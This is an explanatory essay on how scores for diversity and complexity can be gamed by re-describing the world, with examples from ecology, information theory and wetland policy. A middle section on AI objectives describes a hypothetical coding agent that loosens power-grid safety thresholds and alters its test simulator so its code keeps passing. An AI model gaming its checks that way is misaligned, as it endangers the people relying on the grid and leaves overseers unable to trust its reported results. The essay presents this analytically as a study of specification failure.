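# Re-description attacks on measures of complexity, diversity and order

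## What a re-description attack is

A re-description attack is a way of destroying something while a score meant to protect it stays high. The score measures complexity, diversity or order. It might be the number of species in a habitat, or the amount of information in a record of the habitat. Conservation rules use such scores, and a few ethical theories treat complexity as valuable in itself, so a machine or an institution acting on these rules or theories would try to keep the score high. The attack is possible because people apply the formula to a description of a pond or forest, which someone has to write using some set of categories and units.

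A *structure measure* is a rule that assigns a score for complexity, diversity or order to a description of the world. The *description* consists of the categories, units and encoding used to represent the world. The *protected referent* is the actual ecosystem, organism or artifact whose survival the measure is meant to protect. The word "attack" comes from computer security and does not imply malice here. A careless official or a learning algorithm can carry one out without anyone planning it.

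### Three species in a pond

Suppose a pond has two species of frog and one species of newt. Under a local rule, the number of species on the pond's register must not fall below the current three. A developer wants to fill in the shallow end, where the newts breed. The more common frog has a spotted form and a plain form, and the developer persuades the registrar to list them as separate species. The developer then fills in the shallow end and the newts die out, which still leaves three species on the register.

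| Stage | Living in the pond | On the register | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | two frog species, one newt | two frogs, one newt | 3 |
| After the new entry | two frog species, one newt | three frogs, one newt | 4 |
| After the filling-in | two frog species | three frogs | 3 |

The developer has complied with the rule at every stage. If $W$ is the state of the pond, $D$ the method of describing it and $M$ the measure, then the rule sets a minimum for $M(D(W))$, but the people who wanted the rule care about $W$. Anyone who controls $D$ can keep the number above the minimum without looking after the pond. And since many different states of the world share one description, anyone who controls $W$ can replace the pond with something cheaper that has the same description.

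The developer's method was *splitting*, dividing one category into several so that a count rises with no change in the world. Someone can also leave the categories alone and change the encoding. Suppose the rule had set a minimum size for the compressed file of survey data, as a rough measure of how much there is to know about the pond. A surveyor who starts to log each sighting to the microsecond instead of the hour adds digits that barely compress, so the file grows. The third method leaves both the categories and the encoding alone and adds *cheap proxy structure*, something easy to produce that scores as well as the protected referent. The developer puts a concrete tank with three kinds of pet-shop fish beside the pond, the register goes up to six, and the developer drains the pond. The attack works because the rule counts species without regard to which species they are or how they got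 there.

Each of these attacks has two steps. First, re-description (or the easy substitute) raises the score above the floor without changing the protected thing. Someone can then destroy part of the protected thing until the score falls back to the floor. Different people may take the two steps years apart, and an inspector who checks each step separately will find little to object to, because the first kills no animals and the second keeps the score within the rule. Re-description can also hide a loss instead of raising a score. If the rule requires every listed group to remain present, a registrar can merge frogs and newts into "amphibians", so that one surviving frog satisfies the rule even if every newt is gone.

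### Honest reclassification

Banning splits would be a poor defence, because biologists split species for good reasons. For example, frogs that look alike sometimes turn out not to interbreed. An honest split is based on evidence about the frogs, regardless of its effect on the count. It also applies to the past. If the pond holds three frog species now, it held three last year, so the starting score should have been four, and the loss of the newts reduced it to three. The developer's scheme works only by comparing a count under the new categories with a baseline under the old ones, so an authority can block it by recalculating the baseline after every reclassification.

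Recalculating the baseline doesn't stop a registrar from choosing a classification for its score, though. Taxonomists disagree, so a registrar may have a dozen defensible classifications to pick from. Suppose a rule allows the loss of up to a tenth of the species. Losing the newt breaks the rule if the list has three species, but not if the list divides the frogs into nine forms, even with the baseline recalculated. Choosing the second list for that reason is an attack on the measure, even if each classification is honest.

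In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a strong reason to doubt that a formal test exists to separate real categories from contrived ones. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents it, is the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet an emerald not examined before that time would be green according to the first generalization and blue according to the second.

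Goodman answered the natural objection that "grue" has a date in its definition by introducing a partner predicate, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the time and bleen otherwise. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning determines which one is right.

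A pond register could contain such a category, "frewt", which covers newts recorded before 1 January and tadpoles recorded later. A list whose third entry is "frewt" keeps that entry after the last newt has died, because newly recorded tadpoles count as frewts.

Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he preferred the one whose predicates people had used more in past predictions, and they had used "green" far more than "grue". Applied to registers, this test favours categories that biologists used for prediction before building permits depended on them. It is useful but conservative, because the category for a newly discovered frog has no such history, though Goodman allowed a predicate to inherit entrenchment from an older one that it derives from.

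### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Counting is the crudest structure measure. Two more refined ones come from information theory, and both depend on the description as well.

*Shannon entropy* measures how unpredictable a category is. If category $x$ turns up with probability $p(x)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. The winners of many races can be reported in binary with an average of 2 bits per race by using shorter codewords for likelier winners, from one digit for the favourite to six for each of the last four horses. A fixed-length code would need 3 bits. The entropy is also 2 bits, and no code that can be decoded without ambiguity has a lower average. Now suppose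 that a clerk records the favourite under two names, depending on whether it wears a red or a blue blanket, and that it wins equally often in each. One category with probability 1/2 becomes two with probability 1/4, and the entropy rises to 2.5 bits, although the horses and the races are the same. Ecologists apply the same formula to species, using shares of the population instead of chances of winning, so splitting a species into two categories also raises the entropy.

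*Kolmogorov complexity*, which needs no probabilities, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. For example, the Python program `print("01"*500000)` outputs a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. The program has 18 characters, or 144 bits, so the string's complexity in Python is at most 144 bits. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. The counting argument in Bédard's notes shows that fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. With $c=20$ that is less than one in a million, so a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million bits, and noise scores about as high as any string of its length can. Bédard also proves that no program can compute the complexity of every string, so in practice people compress the string and use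 the size of the output as an upper bound.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

Complexity in Python differs from complexity in Lisp. This looks like an open door for re-description, and the *invariance theorem* half closes it. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, state it as follows: for any two universal languages $L_1$ and $L_2$ there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $s$,

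$$|K_{L_1}(s)-K_{L_2}(s)|<C.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $L_2$ written in $L_1$. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest $L_2$ program for $s$ gives an $L_1$ program for $s$. The interpreter has the same length whatever $s$ is, so the complexity of $s$ in $L_1$ exceeds its complexity in $L_2$ by at most that length. The same argument works with the languages swapped.

Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the three inventors of the measure, thought that the constant would do little harm. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote his 1965 guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the text of *War and Peace* has a practically unique complexity. This seems fair for a long novel, but the Latin names of two frogs and a newt come to only about 50 characters, or 400 bits, and a difference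 of a few hundred bits can be as large as the whole record. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on short sequences, treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem for this reason.

The problem is worse if someone can choose the language after seeing the object. The theorem covers all strings once the two languages are fixed, but it doesn't limit how large the constant may be. Delahaye and Zenil describe how to exploit this. For any string, however patternless, one can build a language that is ordinary except that one very short program outputs that string, which moves the complexity from the program into the language. By similar means one can reverse the order of two strings, so that the simpler becomes the more complex. They also imagine a machine designed so that a row of $n$ zeros scores higher than any other string of $n$ digits. Survey sheets from a drained pond are rows of zeros, so an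 authority that scored its sheets on such a machine would rank the drained pond above the living one.

The repair is to choose the language before anyone records the object, and to choose one that people already use for other things. Delahaye and Zenil looked for a firmer solution, a class of "natural" languages that agree with one another. They compared the outputs of 4,096 tiny Turing machines with those of 256 cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a simple rule). The two rankings of three-digit strings matched once they had grouped each string with its mirror image and its digit-flipped version, but such short strings are limited evidence. Even with a fixed language, a surveyor who can decide what goes into the record can still change the string and raise the score.

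Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, connects the constant with Goodman's riddle. Some hypotheses are longer in a language that has "grue" and no "green", but its speakers can define "green" once and refer back to it, so the extra length is a constant. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-*n* effect", which fades as learning problems grow. He makes an exception for languages that differ in expressive power, where the lengths may differ exponentially. His argument is less reassuring in conservation, where *n* is often three, than it is for someone learning about the world at large.

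### When the agent replaces its own categories

In these examples, somebody tampers with a description from outside. An agent that learns may have to change its description even without tampering, and de Blanc (2011) asked in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* what then happens to the agent's goal. He uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment, and programmers define the goal over the states of that model. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If quantum physics replaces classical physics in its model, the new model may contain no atoms. The agent then faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning and it cannot plan until the goal has one.

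He proposes constructing a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones and giving each new state $x$ the value $U(\phi(x))$, where $U$ is the old goal. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five cells. A hill-climbing program searched for maps in both directions that made the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the map from new to old sent the ends to the ends and the middle cell to each of the two old middle cells with probability about one half, and the agent still wanted to be at the right-hand end.

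The criterion for choosing the map contains no term for the agent's goal. De Blanc scores maps by how well they preserve predictions, and he requires that the labels on the states make no difference. This is a mathematical version of the honest reclassification of the frogs. But his search found several local optima. An agent that could choose among acceptable maps according to the score each one gave it would be in the same position as the registrar with a dozen taxonomies. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and it is computationally infeasible for large ones.

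### Why the optimiser's ability matters

The developer had to think of splitting the frog. A weak optimiser may never find the trick, so a score can work well for years. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* informally illustrates the danger of strong optimisation with an AI that has 950 of the 1,000 bytes that specify a worthwhile life. It might produce none of the value, rather than the 95 percent one would hope for.

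Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches, which have four settings between them. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent has the first three values right but values the crash at 1.0. It chooses each setting with a probability proportional to $e^{kv}$, where $v$ is the agent's value for that setting and $k$ is its optimising power. At $k=0$ it picks at random, and the expected human value is 0.5. This falls to 0.49 at $k=1$, 0.26 at $k=10$ and below 0.01 at $k=50$. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a single wrong value is enough to allow a catastrophe of this kind. They also prove that such a value function can pass the designers' test, but leave open how often training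 would produce one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. Their theorem concerns fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, such as a species count. The agent knows its environment and picks whatever policy maximises the expected proxy reward $\hat r$, an imperfect stand-in for the designer's true preferences $r^*$. The paper compares two baselines. A policy chosen in ignorance is useless but does little harm, like a robot with an untrained network that just falls over. A capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world and leaves a value $\bar V$ near zero, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. The paper sets a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between these baselines and calls anything below it catastrophic.

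The theorem has two further conditions. The true values of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution, and they must carry no information about what the agent can bring about. If the agent nevertheless performs at or above the threshold, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

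The left side is the information that the proxy carries about the true preferences. On the right, $p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)$ is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent aiming at outcome $o$ can bring it about, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities of heads. Suppose that $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ is one in a million for the most attainable outcome, the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001. The second factor is then about 4 bits, so the designer has to convey about 4 million bits, whereas stating "The number of species must not fall" takes a few hundred.

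The independence condition is severe because real outcomes resemble one another. A pond with 101 newts is about as good as a pond with 100. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known clusters, with equal value inside each cluster and independent values between them. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole cluster is. They argue that clusters can be as hard to reach as single outcomes, but they assume a deterministic environment in which either all members of a cluster are attainable or none are. The bound shrinks when clusters are large and easy to reach. The result is best read as a reason to expect trouble from short objectives in varied environments, and it does not establish how much trouble a particular pond rule would cause.

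One of their illustrations comes close to re-description. A coding agent runs software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. The reward function stays fixed, because the simulator, like a species register, is part of the world the agent can act on.

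Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from a baseline, the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. For any positive limit on information, however small, there is some proxy within the limit and some degree of restraint at which the agent beats the baseline, as long as some of the baseline policies are at times better than others. A warden who uses a species count to choose between two mowing schedules is restrained in roughly this way, since neither schedule alters the register. But software that controls the land, the survey and the register could carry out every one of the attacks on the pond.

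## Splitting one species into many

The pond register used the simplest measure of diversity in ecology, *species richness*, the number of species present. A species with one surviving member adds as much to richness as a species with a million. Ecologists also have measures that give common species more weight, but a splitter can raise these just as easily. Measures that account for similarity between species are harder to raise by splitting, but they need a table of similarities that someone has to fill in.

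### Hill numbers

Suppose that species $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the individuals in a community. The *Hill number* of order $q$, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973, is

$$D_q(p)=\Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where the sum runs over the species present. The order $q$ can be any number from zero upwards, and it controls how much rare species matter. Order 0 is species richness. At order 1 the formula breaks down, but its limit is $2^H$, where $H$ is the Shannon entropy in bits. Order 2 is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. At infinite order only the commonest species matters, and the limit is $1/\max_i p_i$.

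The choice of order can greatly change the Hill number. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, notes that there are eight species of great ape but 99.99 percent of individual great apes are human. Their Hill number is therefore 8 at order 0 and barely above 1 at order 2. Leinster warns that a scientist could pick, knowingly or not, whichever order best supports a conclusion. He recommends plotting the Hill number for every order $q$, a curve ecologists call a *diversity profile*.

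A community of $n$ equally common species has a Hill number of $n$ at every order, so ecologists read the Hill number as an *effective number of species*. The eight horses in Bédard's race had an entropy of 2 bits, so their effective number at order 1 was four. The clerk raised this to about 5.7 by recording the favourite under two blankets.

### The oil company and the islands

Many ecologists report the entropy itself, but percentage changes in entropy are misleading. Leinster adapts an example from the ecologist Lou Jost. An oil company plans work that will kill all the wildlife on eight of a group of 16 equal-sized islands. No species lives on more than one island, and each island has an effective number of 4. The whole group has an effective number of $16\times 4=64$ before the work and 32 afterwards, so the work would halve the diversity.

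The entropy falls from 6 bits to 5, so the company's lawyers can tell a court that five sixths of the diversity, or 83 percent, will survive. The environmentalists' lawyers can reply that 83 percent will be lost, because the doomed islands have an entropy of 5 bits out of a total of 6. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The distortion grows with the number of species. If a plague wipes out 90 percent of a million equally common species, the entropy falls by only 17 percent, whereas it falls by 21 percent when a community of four equally common species loses one.

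The lawyers in this example exploit the logarithmic scale and leave the list of species unchanged. A court can stop them by insisting on effective numbers, also called Hill numbers. These obey the *replication principle*: if $n$ islands of equal size have no species in common and each has diversity $d$, the group has diversity $nd$. Destroying half of the islands therefore halves the score.

The principle does not help when the islands share their species. If all 16 had the same four species in the same proportions, the Hill number would be the same before and after the work. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, give the example of a well-mixed forest whose diversity does not change when half of it burns down, because the formula uses only relative abundances. A rule that sets a minimum diversity therefore also needs a minimum area or number of organisms.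 Abundance can also be defined in different ways. Leinster and Meckes allow a count of individuals, biomass or ground cover, and a legal unit may include both wild and captive-bred animals.

### A split that doubles the score

Leinster illustrates splitting with three wholly dissimilar species whose shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. New genetic evidence leads taxonomists to divide the most common species into two equally common ones, so the shares become 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, although the organisms have not changed. This halves the largest share, so the diversity of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33.

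The following extension of his example, which is not in the book, turns it into an attack. Suppose someone exterminates the first two species. The survivor is now the whole community, which scores 1 at every order. If a registrar then lists the survivor as two equally common species with nothing in common, the score rises to 2. At infinite order this is higher than the original 1.67, although two of the three species are extinct.

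Publishing the whole diversity profile would expose this version of the attack, because richness has still fallen from 3 to 2. But the registrar could split the surviving species into three equal parts, which gives a score of 3 at every order. The original community never scored higher than that, so setting a minimum for the entire profile would not have protected the two lost species.

### Allowing for resemblance

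Tom Leinster and the mathematical biologist Christina Cobbold proposed a family of measures in 2012 that weakens this attack. Each pair of species gets a similarity $Z_{ij}$ between 0, for species with nothing in common, and 1, for identical species. From these numbers one calculates how *ordinary* species $i$ is, meaning how similar it is on average to an individual drawn at random from the community:

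$$(Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j.$$

A rare thorn bush is quite ordinary in a region full of other thorn bushes. The Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order $q$ puts this ordinariness where the Hill number had the species' own share:

$$D_q^Z(p)=\Bigl(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)},\qquad D_\infty^Z(p)=\frac{1}{\max_i (Zp)_i}.$$

If all distinct species have similarity 0, the formula reduces to the Hill number. Leinster calls this the naive model and stresses that anyone who uses Hill numbers has chosen it, knowingly or not. The score is now an effective number of equally common and *completely dissimilar* species.

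The measure resists splitting because of two properties. The first, the *identical-species property*, is that merging two identical species into one, or dividing one species into two identical ones, leaves the diversity unchanged. Each individual still resembles the rest of the community as much as before, so its ordinariness is the same, and so is the score, which is an average over individuals. The second, *continuity*, is that a small change in the similarities produces only a small change in the score. Splitting a species into two nearly identical ones therefore leaves the score nearly the same.

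Leinster gives the two new species in his example a similarity of 0.9 and finds that the profile hardly changes. Putting his numbers into the formulas gives the following scores.

| Order $q$ | Before the split | Split, halves wholly dissimilar | Split, similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 3.72 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 3.57 | 2.26 |
| ∞ | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.75 |

The full attack now fails. For two equally common species with similarity $z$, Leinster shows that the diversity is $2/(1+z)$ at every order. After the extermination, the two halves of the survivor therefore score $2/1.9=1.05$, far below the original 1.67. Further splitting doesn't rescue the attacker. If a registrar divides the survivor into $k$ equal parts, each with similarity $z$ to every other part, the score is

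$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)z},$$

which stays below $1/z$ however large $k$ becomes. With $z=0.9$ the ceiling is 1.11, so a thousand new species would be no more use than ten.

### Who fills in the similarities

To get back to 1.67 with only two parts, the registrar needs a similarity of 0.2 or less. With unlimited parts, the ceiling is $1/z$, so any similarity below 0.6 is enough.

An ordinary taxonomic rule can supply such a number without any false claim about the animals. For a set of rain-forest butterflies, Leinster uses a similarity of 0.5 for different species of the same genus and 0 for species of different genera. Under that rule, a registrar who divides the surviving species into five equal parts scores $5/(1+4\times0.5)=1.67$, which equals the original score. Elsewhere he illustrates a scale that gives species of the same genus a similarity of 0.8, which limits the score to 1.25, so the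 attack fails. Continuity does not prevent the attack under the first rule, because the similarity between two groups of animals drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as a taxonomist splits them into separate species.

A better design measures similarity between the organisms themselves. Leinster notes that the diversity of order 2 is one divided by the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. A surveyor can therefore estimate it by drawing pairs, comparing their DNA and averaging their similarities, without assigning the organisms to species. Leinster recommends this for microbes, which often have no settled classification. Adding a species name to the list also doesn't affect the result, because the similarities come from the DNA.

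Someone still has to choose the scale for similarity. A common method starts from a distance $d$ between species, such as the amount of genetic difference, and converts it into a similarity $e^{-d}$. Leinster observes that the constant $e$ is arbitrary, so one could equally multiply all the distances by some factor first. If an attacker multiplies them by 16, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.19, and the two halves of the surviving species score 1.69. Recalculating the baseline would not reveal the manipulation, because the three original species had similarity 0, which the new scale leaves unchanged.

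A survey of six butterfly species in the canopy and understorey of a forest in Ecuador shows how much the choice of similarity matrix matters. If all species are treated as wholly dissimilar, the canopy is more diverse, with an order-2 diversity of 3.68 against 3.21 for the understorey. If species in the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the understorey is more diverse, at 2.84 against 2.43, because most of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus. Someone who had to preserve the more diverse layer could therefore justify felling either one. Leinster regards such disagreements as useful, since a community may well gain genetic diversity while losing diversity of form. But they are a problem when a rule lets the regulated party choose the matrix. An authority can prevent this by fixing the kind of similarity, the part of the genome and the scale before anyone applies for a permit.

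### When fewer species score higher

Even when the similarities between species are recorded accurately, measured diversity can rise when a species goes extinct. Leinster and Meckes imagine a forest with one species of oak and ten species of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species makes pines a larger share of the forest, so the diversity should fall. Removing that species must then raise it. If the pines have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and none to the oak, losing the eleventh pine raises the order-2 diversity from 1.30 to 1.32, provided the remaining species are still equally common.

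The two mathematicians also considered a manager with complete control over abundances. They proved that for any symmetric table of similarities, some distribution of abundances maximises diversity at every order at once. One of their examples is a pond with two species of frog and one of newt, like the pond in the developer's scheme. The frogs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the newt, and the best mixture is about 26 percent of each frog and 48 percent newt. From their formulas, the maximum diversity is 1.46. It would fall to 1.05 without the newt, so a manager trying to maximise diversity has a strong reason to keep it. Without one of the frogs it would be 1.43, so the manager could exterminate a frog species and lose only 2 percent of the achievable score.

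For some tables, the best mixture leaves out a species. Suppose a middle species has similarity 1 to each of two others, which have similarity 0 to each other. The best mixture is then half one outer species and half the other. Leinster uses the same table to show that the diversity of infinite order can jump. If the middle species makes up 1 percent of the community and the outer two share the rest equally, the score is 1, but it doubles to 2 when the last member of the middle species dies.

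This table is an extreme case, and Leinster and Meckes identify conditions that rule such results out. The best mixture is unique and keeps every species if the similarities come from an evolutionary or taxonomic tree, or if each species' similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. They also defend the mixtures that omit species. They argue that our instinct to keep every species assumes that the distinction between species is highly valuable, and that anyone who believes this should choose low similarities to reflect it.

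That advice makes splitting easier again, because splitting raises the score more when similarities are low. With a similarity of 0.9, a spurious division of one species adds 5 percent to the score of a community that contains nothing else. The extinction of a real sister species with the same similarity lowers the score by the same amount. No value of $z$ gives the real species a high value without also rewarding the spurious split. A conservation authority that wants to protect close relatives therefore needs a separate rule, such as a minimum population for each species, and will have to define what counts as a species to apply it.

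### Taxonomic inflation

Taxonomists have made large changes to what they count as a species, for reasons that have little to do with any score. From the 1960s to the 1980s, most specialists on vertebrates used the *biological species concept*, which defines a species as a set of populations that do not interbreed with others in nature. In 1983 the ornithologist Joel Cracraft proposed a *phylogenetic species concept*, which defines a species as the smallest population that differs from others in some heritable way. The newer test is easier to apply, because taxonomists don't have to find out whether two populations on different mountains would mate, and it usually recognises more species.

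*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) measured the difference using groups of organisms that biologists had classified under both kinds of species concept. The phylogenetic surveys had 48 percent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. In the same year, Nick Isaac, James Mallet and Georgina Mace called the trend "taxonomic inflation", with primates as a leading example. They complained that many of the new species were old subspecies that taxonomists had promoted to species.

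*Predictors of taxonomic splitting and its role in primate conservation* (Creighton, Luo et al., 2021) compares a 1982 checklist of 181 primate species with a 2016 list of 503. Only 40 of the added species had never been described as a subspecies or population of another species. If a government had required in 1982 that the number of primate species never fall below 181, and had not revised that baseline, 322 of the species on the 2016 list could die out without violating the requirement.

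The number of recognized mammal species as a whole has also grown, though to a lesser extent. According to *Species splitting increases estimates of evolutionary history at risk* (Robuchon, Faith and colleagues, 2019), it rose from 4,629 in 1993 to 6,495 in 2018, mostly through splits. By 2025 the Mammal Diversity Database listed more than 6,700. In August 2025 a specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which maintains the Red List of threatened species, concluded that there are four species of giraffe instead of one.

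Many taxonomists reject the word "inflation", which suggests that the new species are worth less than the old ones. Robuchon and colleagues attribute the splits to taxonomic progress as well as to the change of species concept. Fieldwork and cheap DNA sequencing have revealed *cryptic species*, which look alike but have separate histories. In *"Taxonomic inflation" in the historical context of mammalogy and conservation*, Gippoliti and Groves answer the critics by pointing to taxonomy's low standing within evolutionary biology for most of the twentieth century. If they are right, the short lists of 1980 partly reflect neglect, and are a poor standard for judging whether later lists are inflated.

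*Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*, which discusses the new concept in birds and primates, objects more specifically that promoting every distinguishable population to a species loses information about how closely populations are related and how far they have diverged. Two recently separated lemur populations add as much to a species count as a lemur and a gorilla do. The similarity table in the Leinster–Cobbold measure would keep this information.

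Creighton and colleagues tested whether human interests had driven the primate splits. If conservationists were splitting the animals they cared about, genera with more conservation research should have gained more species. If geneticists were finding ever finer differences, so should genera with more genetic research. The team counted 2,222 conservation papers and 688 genetics papers across 50 genera, and controlled for region and the number of species in 1982. Neither kind of research predicted splitting (p = 0.18 and 0.21), and both estimates were slightly negative.

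They also tested a biological explanation, that genera that form new lineages quickly should contain more young species for the new methods to discover. To keep the splits themselves from inflating the rate of lineage formation, the team counted only lineages older than a fixed date on the evolutionary tree. This rate did not predict splitting either (p = 0.48). These results count against a strong bias, but the tests could have missed a moderate one. The number of papers is a rough measure of interest, and the team had to drop eight genera from the biological test because the species in each did not form a single branch of the tree.

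Splitting can also change which animals count as threatened. Under one Red List criterion, a species may qualify as Vulnerable if it has fewer than 1,000 mature individuals in the wild. If a species with 1,600 is split into two with 800 each, both new species meet the criterion, although the original did not. Creighton and colleagues therefore expected the most heavily split genera to show the largest rise in the proportion of threatened species. They found no such link (p = 0.98), and they cite a similar result for birds.

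Taxonomists usually split species to gain more protection for them or simply to improve the taxonomy. Critics sometimes suspect that researchers do it to attract attention and money for the animals they study. None of these studies describes a split made to let a species die. The primate list is good evidence that species counts depend on classification, but it doesn't show that anyone has exploited this in an attack. It does show that an attacker could draw on many splits made in good faith.

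### Measuring evolutionary history

*Phylogenetic diversity*, which the biologist Daniel Faith defined in 1992, is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on their evolutionary tree, usually in millions of years. If taxonomists divide one species into two that separated $\theta$ million years ago, the total rises by $\theta$, so a more recent split adds less. If the two halves are identical, $\theta$ is zero and the total stays the same, much as in the Leinster–Cobbold measure.

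Robuchon and colleagues examined the case of rhinoceroses. The IUCN recognised five species, including the white rhinoceros, which had a northern and a southern subspecies. Some taxonomists had argued since 2010 that the two subspecies were separate species, and estimates of when they diverged ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 million years ago. The five species have a total phylogenetic diversity of 59.1 million years. Recognising the northern white rhinoceros as a separate species would raise the species count by 20 percent, but phylogenetic diversity by at most 2.4 percent.

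With this split, the Sumatran rhinoceros could go extinct without breaching a floor of five species. The extinction would still breach a floor on phylogenetic diversity, because the Sumatran rhinoceros has a branch 14.2 million years long, and losing it would reduce the total from 59.1 to 46.3 million years even with the most generous date for the split. The branch length added by the split would not make up for the loss of even the Indian or the Javan rhinoceros, which have the shortest branches in the family at 4.3 million years each.

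Conservation planners often use a related score, the evolutionary history that they expect to lose. They multiply the length of each branch by the probability that all the species descended from it will die out, and add up the results. Suppose that the two halves of a split species have extinction probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and that their extinctions are independent. Before the split, the whole branch disappears only if both halves die, with probability $p_1p_2$. Afterwards each half has a branch of length $\theta$ of its own, and the expected loss rises by

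$$\theta\,(p_1+p_2-p_1p_2).$$

This is never negative, so recognising a species makes the situation look worse although no animal has died. For the rhinoceros family, the expected loss rises from 29.0 million years to between 29.2 and 30.4, depending on the date of the split. Robuchon and colleagues note that merging species has exactly the opposite effect. An agency with a target for reducing expected loss could therefore appear to make progress by merging species or refusing to recognise a valid split.

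Treating the white rhinoceros as one species hid the decline of its northern subspecies. The Red List classed the species as a whole as Near Threatened, and the study gave it a 0.4 percent chance of extinction within 50 years. The northern subspecies was Critically Endangered, a category to which the study assigned a 97 percent chance. Because it was grouped with the numerous southern subspecies, it was part of the rhinoceros species with the lowest priority. The last northern male died in 2018. Robuchon and colleagues suggest that recognizing the northern subspecies as a separate species earlier might have brought it dedicated conservation work.

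They also found a problem with how researchers check whether a priority score is robust to splitting. An earlier study had compared the scores of the same species names before and after a revision and found little change, but a name can refer to fewer animals after a split. For example, suppose the score is the amount of evolutionary history conservationists could expect to save by making a species safe, and a species is split into two halves that separated a million years ago, with extinction probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If the safer half keeps the old name, the split raises the score for that name by 0.05 million years. If the more threatened half keeps it, the score rises by 0.45 million years. The score for the original set of animals, both halves together, rises by 0.95 million years.

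Phylogenetic diversity does not fix the date of the split, so an analyst can choose it. Moving the date from 0.2 to 0.8 million years ago raises the northern white rhinoceros from below the Indian rhinoceros in priority to above it. Both dates are within the range that geneticists have published.

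## Ponds counted as wetlands and plantations counted as forests

The measured area of wetland or forest depends on which acres someone decides to count. Area still looks harder to re-describe than a list of species, because surveyors can measure a marsh on an aerial photograph. Taxonomists can split one species into two, but they can't do that to an acre. If the category includes something cheap to make, though, such as a farm pond or a timber plantation, people can replace the original wetland or forest with it while the total stays the same or even rises.

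### No net loss of wetlands

The 48 adjoining US states have lost more than half of their wetlands since European colonization. In 1988 a panel, the National Wetlands Policy Forum, proposed a national goal of "no net loss", which President George H. W. Bush later adopted as federal policy. Under this goal, people can drain or fill a wetland if an equal area is gained elsewhere. The Fish and Wildlife Service, a federal agency, tracks the total by comparing aerial and satellite images of several thousand sample plots. It found average losses of 458,000 acres a year between the 1950s and the 1970s, falling to about 59,000 by 1997.

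In March 2006 the U.S. government announced the first net gain in wetlands since its records began in 1954. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's press release, *Secretaries Norton and Johanns Commend Gains In U.S. Wetlands* (2006), reported a gain of 191,800 acres between 1998 and 2004. It broke this total into a gain of 715,300 acres of shallow water and a loss of 523,500 acres of swamp and marsh, and mentioned that the gains included water traps on golf courses. Dahl acknowledged in *Status and Trends of Wetlands in the Conterminous United States*, the survey behind the announcement, that gains would not have exceeded losses without the new ponds.

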